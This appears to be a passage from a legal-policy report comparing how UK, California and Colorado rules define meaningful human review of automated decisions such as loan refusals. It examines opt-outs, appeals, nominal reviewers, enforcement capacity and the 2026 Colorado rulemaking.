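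The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and, according to ICO's *Technology*, planned to finish it that winter. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Commission will also write a statutory code of practice, and Rijo says it will take the code into account when enforcing the law.

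### The safeguards after an automated refusal

If a significant decision was solely automated, the organisation must give the person information about it and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, which is a form of review on request. Human involvement, by contrast, comes before the decision and determines whether she has these rights.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets a fairly high standard for the review. The reviewer should have suitable training, the authority to change the decision and all the data the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the applicant. The organisation must act on the request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex. If reviewers regularly change decisions, the organisation should look for a fault in the system. However, the draft does not require the reviewer to be new to the case.

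The explanation has to be about the individual decision. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the bank's system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. She could then point out, for example, that a missed payment on her record was someone else's.

As written, this is stronger than the rights in Brazil, where software can carry out the review, and South Korea, where an organisation can suspend a decision without having anyone reconsider it.

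The rules may also apply more widely than companies expect. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that new examples in the draft seem to extend them to more decisions and industries, such as shops that set different prices for different customers. A retailer could hardly have an employee consider each price, so it would have to offer the safeguards if a price significantly affected someone.

### California's three conditions

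The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes and enforces regulations under the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Software substantially replaces it if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must:

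1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An employee who has full authority but reads only the score would normally fail the second condition. But the regulations do not specify who decides what is relevant, so a lender could show its employee the score and a three-line summary and argue that nothing else was relevant.

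| | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test is | "Meaningful" in the Act, with details in draft guidance | Binding regulations |
| What the reviewer must know | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| What the reviewer must consider | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
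| Power to change the decision | Required | Required |
| Record of the review | Recommended | Not part of the definition |
| What people get if involvement falls short | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest | Advance notice, information on request, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal |

California's rules cover far fewer organisations. They apply to decisions that provide or deny lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Government bodies are not "businesses" under the law, so the rules do not cover their decisions to refuse public benefits.

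Many small companies are exempt too. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules apply only to a business that has annual revenue of more than about $28 million, processes the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

### An opt-out or an appeal

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people before or when it collects the data it plans to use. In the notice, it must explain how the software contributes to the decision and what will happen if someone opts out. If an employee takes part but does not meet the three conditions, the business must also describe what that employee does. For example, it might write that an employee "confirms the system's recommendation".

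If someone opts out before the processing starts, the business must not use the technology on them. If they opt out later, the business must stop within 15 business days. The regulations do not expressly require it to withdraw a decision it has already made, so someone who opts out after a refusal may gain nothing.

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to use the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and consider whatever the applicant submits. The appeal must also be easy to make. The same employee could apparently handle both the decision and the appeal, as under Colorado's repealed 2024 Act, but here she must look at more than the score.

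Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, since an opt-out requires a second process for anyone who asks, including people the software would have approved. The one advantage of an appeal over an opt-out for applicants is that it still helps those who ignored the first notice. But a person who loses a flat while waiting for an appeal would have been better off with a human decision from the start.

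The regulations require neither an opt-out nor an appeal for some decisions about work and education. An employer can let software reject job applicants if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Similar exceptions cover college admissions and the allocation of work and pay, but none covers promotion or dismissal. The hiring exception is large, and the UK regulator found that nominal human involvement was common in recruitment. A rejected applicant can still ask how the software reached its result but has no right under these rules to have a person reconsider it.

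### How California's rules became narrower

The CPPA originally planned to cover software that assists human decisions. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that the reviewer uses its output as a key factor. The *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), published that November, kept this wording. Under that version, a lender could not have avoided the rules by adding even a careful employee if she still relied heavily on the software's score.

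The final text dropped "substantially facilitate" and limited the notice and opt-out duties to significant decisions. The 2024 proposal would also have applied those duties to extensive profiling and the training of ADMT, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

Political and industry pressure is the most likely explanation. StateScoop reported that the agency's board removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" because Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups had urged it not to overregulate the AI market. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the draft conflicted with existing rights and exemptions in the privacy statute (CalChamber, 2025).

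The CPPA said it removed the references to AI to "further simplify implementation at this time", which suggests it had made other cuts with the same aim. One commenter warned that companies could now claim their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed, because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making, whatever it is called.

Removing the word "AI" from California's rules changed little, but removing "substantially facilitate" excluded decisions in which an employee reads the file but usually follows the score. Colorado's replacement law is broader here because it covers software that "materially influences" a decision.

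The rulemaking took about ten months. According to CPPA (2025), the agency opened it on 22 November 2024, extended the comment period because of the Los Angeles wildfires and issued a revised text in May 2025. Lowenstein Sandler reported that the board unanimously approved the final version that July. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made the regulations effective from 1 January 2026, but the ADMT duties start a year later.

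### What each option costs a company

A company in the United Kingdom or California can give human reviewers a real role, or openly automate its decisions and offer the required safeguards. The UK regulator has told employers that they can choose either option. A company might also be tempted to keep a nominal reviewer and document the role as real. National Law Review calls human involvement an "exception" that lets organisations avoid "burdensome compliance activities", as long as the involvement is sufficient.

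Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses 4,000 of them. Five percent of the people refused ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour.

| Approach | Employees' work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Real involvement | 10,000 applications at 10 minutes each | 1,667 |
| Nominal involvement | 10,000 applications at 1 minute each | 167 |
| Open automation with human review on request | 200 reviews at 30 minutes each | 100 |

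Open automation takes the least staff time, and would until more than about 8% of refused applicants asked for a review. A nominal reviewer saves the lender no staff time by comparison. Open automation also directs employees' attention to the people who think the software made a mistake.

A business can use a nominal reviewer to avoid the cost of telling people about automated decisions. A UK lender that claims human involvement does not have to explain 4,000 automated refusals or invite people to contest them. A California business that makes the same claim does not send an ADMT notice or have to offer an opt-out or appeal. Fewer people then learn enough to complain. This makes the false claim attractive even where openly automating decisions would cost little, so regulators need a way to check such claims.

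### Telling a real reviewer from a nominal one

A written policy and a ticked box reading "I have considered this application" do little to prove that someone genuinely reviewed a decision, because a nominal reviewer can produce both. In 2019 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggested that companies' monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report (2019). It also said that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. At a more recent ICO discussion, employers and others still said that a key challenge was proving that human involvement was not tokenistic.

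Better evidence would come from records that a company creates in the course of its work:

- which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long;
- how often she disagreed with the software, counted separately for high and low scores;
- how many cases her manager expected her to finish in a day;
- what happened to reviewers who often overrode the software.

Counting disagreements with low scores separately matters because an average can hide the pattern in the recruitment case study. A manager who disagrees with a third of the green ratings and none of the red ones would look independent overall.

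Even with these records, a high rate of agreement may only reflect an accurate model. A regulator could ask the lender to add 100 test applications to the queue without telling the reviewers, each with an income that the software had misread. Catching 80 of the errors would clearly show that the reviewers were reading the files, while catching only three would show that they were not, whatever their job description. Neither the UK guidance nor California's definition of involvement requires such a test, but a company could run one cheaply to prove its case.

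Complaints will probably expose few employees who review decisions in name only. In California, a sworn complaint must state the facts behind each alleged violation under penalty of perjury, and a refused applicant rarely knows what the employee saw. The agency can also open investigations on its own initiative, which is a more promising way to find these reviewers.

In June 2026, critics accused the UK's ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that they likened its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

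The UK regulator's findings on recruitment end with expectations for employers and mention no penalties. It is unclear whether the regulator or a court has yet acted under the new UK articles against an organisation that falsely claimed human involvement. California's regulator cannot enforce the state's ADMT duties before January 2027.

### The refused loan

In version B of the test case, suppose first that a UK bank's software sends the refusal without human involvement. The regulator gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. The bank must explain the refusal and tell the applicant how to contest it. If she asks, an employee must review the refusal, normally within a month. The employee can still refuse the loan.

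If an employee had confirmed the original refusal in under a minute, the bank would say the rules did not apply. The recruitment case study suggests the regulator would disagree if the employee had only glanced at a low score. The bank would have a better argument if she had opened the application and seen that a required document was missing. But a bank that considered its process human would probably not mention these rights in its letter, so the applicant might never dispute this.

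California's new duties would not apply to a refusal in December 2026. From January 2027, the employee's check would probably fail the second of the three conditions if she saw only the score. Lending is on the list of significant decisions, so the bank would then appear to owe the applicant a notice and either an opt-out or an appeal.

However, section 1798.145 of California's Civil Code exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. That law typically covers what a person tells a bank when applying for a consumer loan. Another exemption covers much of the use of credit reports, which a separate federal law regulates. The bank could therefore probably ignore the ADMT rules for an ordinary personal loan, whether or not an employee took part in the decision.

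The applicant might do better if she were borrowing for her own business, because the federal privacy law covers only financial products for personal, family or household use. California's law would still apply only if the lender were large enough, and the exemption for credit reports could exclude some of the data behind her score.

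## Colorado's 2026 definition of meaningful human review

From 1 January 2027, a company in Colorado that refuses someone with the help of software may have to offer them a review by a trained person who can overturn the refusal. The reviewer must consider the evidence and must not default to the software's answer. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, sets these requirements.

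Colorado sets a higher standard for the reviewer than the privacy laws of Brazil, Quebec, China and South Korea. But companies must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the legislature funded less than half a staff position for the new law. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

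### When software matters enough

The Act covers decisions about education, jobs, homes, lending, insurance, healthcare, essential government services and public benefits. It applies if the output of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" the decision. This means the output must be more than a minor ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant. The Act can still cover a refusal that an employee approved.

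A tool that an employee uses only to summarise, organise, translate or draft is not ADMT, so the Act probably does not cover a caseworker's use of an AI-written summary. The Act also excludes technology for preventing fraud. This leaves out people whom the software wrongly flags as fraudsters, who may need human review more than most.

The legislature did not define "non-de minimis". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law (the attorney general's office) offered two possible tests for comment in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

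| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is a minor factor if | Its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count, if the others mattered significantly more |
| Evidence a company can use to show that the output was minor | The decision-maker recorded her own judgment first, never saw the output, disagreed with it, or applied another fixed and documented criterion | She independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

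Both standards start from the presumption that a score about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision matched the score and the decision-maker either saw it or saw information filtered by it. The company has to prove otherwise. This is a good way to deal with nominal reviewers, because the company, not the applicant, has the records.

### Notice, reasons and exemptions

A company must tell people that it uses ADMT before the software influences a decision, though a prominent notice near the point of application is enough. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to send the person three things:

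1. a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it;
2. a simple way to ask for more, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data;
3. an explanation of her rights to correct her data and ask for a human review.

The right to correction covers facts, such as an applicant's income, but not scores, predictions or opinions.

The limit on human review is looser than the "technically feasible" condition in the repealed Act, because a company can now cite cost. In July, the securities industry association SIFMA asked the department to confirm that the limit applies only to human review and not to requests to see or correct data (*Letter to Colorado AG on ADMT Rulemaking* (2026)). The text supports that reading, since the limiting phrase appears only in the clause on review.

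Several sectors have their own arrangements:

| Organisation or product | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms | Count as compliant in their insurance business, but not as employers |
| Hospitals, health insurers and others under the federal health privacy law | Mostly exempt, except as employers |
| Medical devices that the federal drug regulator oversees | Exempt |
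| Schools under the federal student privacy law | Can use their existing correction and appeal procedures |
| Lenders | Not exempt, but can combine the disclosure with the notice that federal credit law requires |

These exemptions remove many of the insurance and healthcare decisions that the law's list appears to cover. A patient whose health insurer uses software to reject a claim will usually have to rely on other appeal rights. Borrowers have more protection than in California, where the rules exclude most of the data used for consumer loans. Small companies have no general exemption.

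### The definition, part by part

The definition applies to the review that follows a refusal, not to the original decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* adds detail to each part of the definition.

**Authority.** The reviewer must be able to approve, modify or override the decision. Under the draft, senior managers must not steer her, and the company must protect her from retaliation. A manager who told reviewers to keep reversals below 5% would break this rule.

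The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The Act does not define the phrase, but for a loan it presumably means payslips and bank statements, not the score that software calculated from them. Considering this evidence is what most clearly distinguishes a real review from a rubber stamp. The word "available" could limit the requirement, since a company may have on file only what it requested on its form. The draft therefore lets applicants attach evidence to their requests.

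The Act requires training in how to conduct the review. The draft lists accuracy and objectivity, the information the system uses, and the subject of the decision as training topics. It sets no minimum hours and, unlike the 2024 federal rules, does not mention automation bias by name.

The requirement that reviewers not default to the output is aimed at automation bias. It is the hardest part of the definition to check, because a reviewer can agree with the software without deferring to it. The draft requires written reasons specific to the evidence, "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". If a lender sent the same two sentences to 100 applicants, the attorney general would have reason to doubt that anyone had read their files.

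The reviewer needs to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it. Developers must give deployers instructions for human review and describe known limitations, though they can withhold trade secrets. If a reviewer knows that a model works poorly for self-employed people, she can look more closely at a self-employed applicant's accounts.

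### What the August draft added

The Act does not require a new reviewer, a deadline or an explanation of the result, all of which the draft required. Under the draft, the reviewer had to be, "whenever feasible", someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. A company had to confirm a request within 10 days and send the result within 45 days. Where possible, it also had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime, which would help a tenant whose lease is ending but not someone still waiting for a loan.

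Under the draft, automated decision-making technology (ADMT) could not assist in the review, so a company could not have a second model advise the reviewer. The Act does not count summarising tools as ADMT, however, so the reviewer could still read an AI-written summary alongside the evidence. The draft also let the reviewer have a faulty system repaired and the decision run again.

The draft matched the type of review to the applicant's complaint. If the software seemed to have malfunctioned, the reviewer could check and correct it. If the software had lacked important information, the reviewer would probably need to look at the applicant's evidence. In one example, software refuses a shopper a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the system worked, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying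 evidence.

That example is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence whenever it is available. It would also miss the common problem of software that works perfectly but refuses a shopper because her credit record contains someone else's debt.

To decide whether a review was commercially reasonable, a company had to weigh seven factors, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. If it refused a review, it had to justify the refusal with specific evidence.

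The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the applicant faced "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Its main example is a low-income tenant whose landlord will not renew her lease because software counted rental violations she had been cleared of. The landlord could avoid the review only by proving that it was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The last exception is worrying because a company often cannot know whether a review would change the outcome until someone does one.

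### The October draft and the final rules

The department published a revised draft on 6 October, 20 days before the public hearing. It chose Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's (2026) letter on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft kept the presumption and the start date of 1 January 2027, but it let companies rebut the presumption by showing that they had applied a fixed cut-off consistently or by presenting other evidence from the time of the decision.

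The final version appears to have broadened the presumption. As Staney describes the adopted text, an output is presumed to matter if it scores, ranks or classifies a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. It seems the decision no longer has to match the output. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree.

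The time factor is especially useful against one-minute approvals. The attorney general may have changed the August standards for reviewers, so companies should not rely on the earlier drafts to prepare for January.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups objected to how easily the Act applies. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the threshold significantly lower than California's in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026). SIFMA, representing the securities industry, asked for a test based on human involvement in *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, and argued that software that only sorts cases for human review does not materially influence the decision. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips advised employers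 that the choice of test would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

The department gave these groups much of what they wanted by choosing Standard 2, since a careful human decision can now fall outside the Act. Crenshaw still objected that the October presumption "penalizes accuracy", because a good reviewer and a good model will often agree. The objection is fair, but the burden is modest. The company can either keep evidence of the reviewer's work or send the disclosure and offer a review to those who ask.

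Lenders that handle many small applications have more reason to worry about the cost of reviews. The store card example gave them a cheap way to comply, but it disadvantaged applicants. The August draft also used California's response times, as the American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) acknowledged on behalf of consumer lenders, so national lenders could use one timetable for both states. But in October the department still required companies to identify their data sources by name, which Crenshaw considered unworkable for businesses that handle large volumes.

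Crenshaw also complained that the department had not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposal's publication in the state register, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. An estimate would have helped both sides, because whether a review is commercially reasonable depends partly on its cost.

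Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups criticised the short time to prepare at the October hearing. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months from the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. The department kept the January date, which left only six weeks to train reviewers under the new rules. In a cover letter, it promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. It had little room to do more because the Act itself applies from 1 January.

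In July, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to close loopholes in the Act (EPIC (2026)). The August draft partly did this by making companies prove that a review was unreasonable. According to EPIC, the three groups called the proposals a positive step in October but warned that deployers could still use some provisions to evade responsibility. The broader presumption in the final rules partly addresses that concern, but under Standard 2 a company may still be able to document a careful review that never happened.

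In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who studies how people contest automated decisions, asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers considered. The August draft already required the reasons. Its list of records included timestamps and the evidence available to the reviewer, but not which documents the reviewer opened. Thornhill's version would make it much easier to identify reviewers who had a full file and ignored it.

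### Who will enforce the Act

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A refused applicant cannot sue a company for ignoring her request, though she keeps her existing rights under discrimination and consumer law. The Act sets no fines of its own but makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The maximum fine is therefore probably $20,000 per violation, the same as under the repealed Act.

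If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must notify it and give it 60 days to do so before suing. This could be the quickest remedy for an applicant who never got her review, because the company can fix the violation by reviewing her case. But it also lets a company wait until someone complains before complying. The attorney general can skip the notice if the violation was knowing or repeated, and the 60-day rule expires on 1 January 2030.

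For the 2026–27 budget year, legislators gave the department $46,190, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 830 working hours a year. If investigating one company's reviews took 40 hours, this would pay for about 20 investigations if the employee did nothing else. The department can also use its existing consumer protection staff, and later budgets may be larger. But thousands of employers, landlords and lenders in the state may use such software, and this funding would pay to investigate few of them.

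The promise to focus on egregious and intentional violations makes sense with so few staff, but it could let companies get away with nominal reviews. A company that trains its reviewers badly and gives them three minutes per case may not intend to break the law, and its conduct would be harder to prove and less likely to attract attention than ignoring every request. The attorney general could still catch such a company with little effort by asking for its records, which deployers must keep for at least three years.

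From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has filed and completed, how many companies received time to fix a violation, and how many failed to fix it. This duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day rule and expires with it, so the Act guarantees only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. Neither has to include how many people asked for human review or how many refusals the reviewers reversed.

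The court order in xAI's lawsuit may also delay enforcement. If xAI's deadline to request an injunction runs from the adoption of the final rules, that deadline is 17 December 2026.

### The refused loan

In version B of the test case, the bank's refusal comes in December 2026, before the Act applies. From January 2027, the bank would have to show that its employee did more than confirm the score. The table shows how the two August tests apply to different versions of the employee's check.

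| What the employee did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the score and confirmed the refusal in under a minute | Act applies | Act applies |
| Saw the score, studied the whole application and agreed | Act probably applies | Act probably does not apply |
| Recorded a refusal before seeing the score | Act probably does not apply | Act probably does not apply if she had reviewed substantial information |
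| Refused because the applicant's income was below a fixed minimum | Act probably does not apply | Unclear in August; probably does not apply under the October draft |

The one-minute check meets neither standard. The employee considered only the score, so the score determined the outcome just as it would have if the software had sent the refusal itself. The two standards give different results only when the employee reviews the application carefully. Under Standard 2, the bank benefits from employing careful reviewers, which is reasonable, but their applicants lose the right to a second review.

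The bank should not succeed if it argues that it applied a fixed cut-off by refusing everyone below the same score. Standard 1 expressly refers to *other* criteria, and a cut-off based on the model's score is not independent of the model. If the final rules let a score threshold count, almost any lender could use one to escape the Act.

Suppose the applicant's score was low because the bank had recorded only half of her income. Under the August draft, a compliant review would go as follows:

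1. Within 30 days of the refusal, the bank sends its notice, with the main reasons and an explanation of her rights.
2. She asks for a review and attaches her payslips.
3. Within 10 days, the bank confirms that it has received her request.
4. A trained employee who had no part in the refusal, and does not report to the person who made it, compares the payslips with the application. She knows which factors lowered the score but gets no advice from a model.
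5. Within 45 days of the request, the bank tells the applicant whether it will lend to her, what the reviewer considered and why she reached that decision.

If the applicant asks for a review on the day the notice arrives, she should have an answer within 75 days of the refusal. The reviewer can still refuse her, for instance because her debts are too high even with the correct income. She could also have the income figure corrected and the decision rerun, and the bank could use its software for the rerun.

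The bank could try to avoid the review by calling it commercially unreasonable. A personal loan is probably not a basic human need, so the presumption probably would not apply, but the bank would still need specific evidence. That evidence would be hard to find because reading a few payslips takes minutes and the bank already employs people who handle applications. If the bank ignored her, she could complain to the attorney general, and the bank might get another 60 days to do the review.

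In version A, the new Act, like the 2024 Act, leaves unclear whether a state benefits agency is a deployer, so a claimant may have no right to human review.
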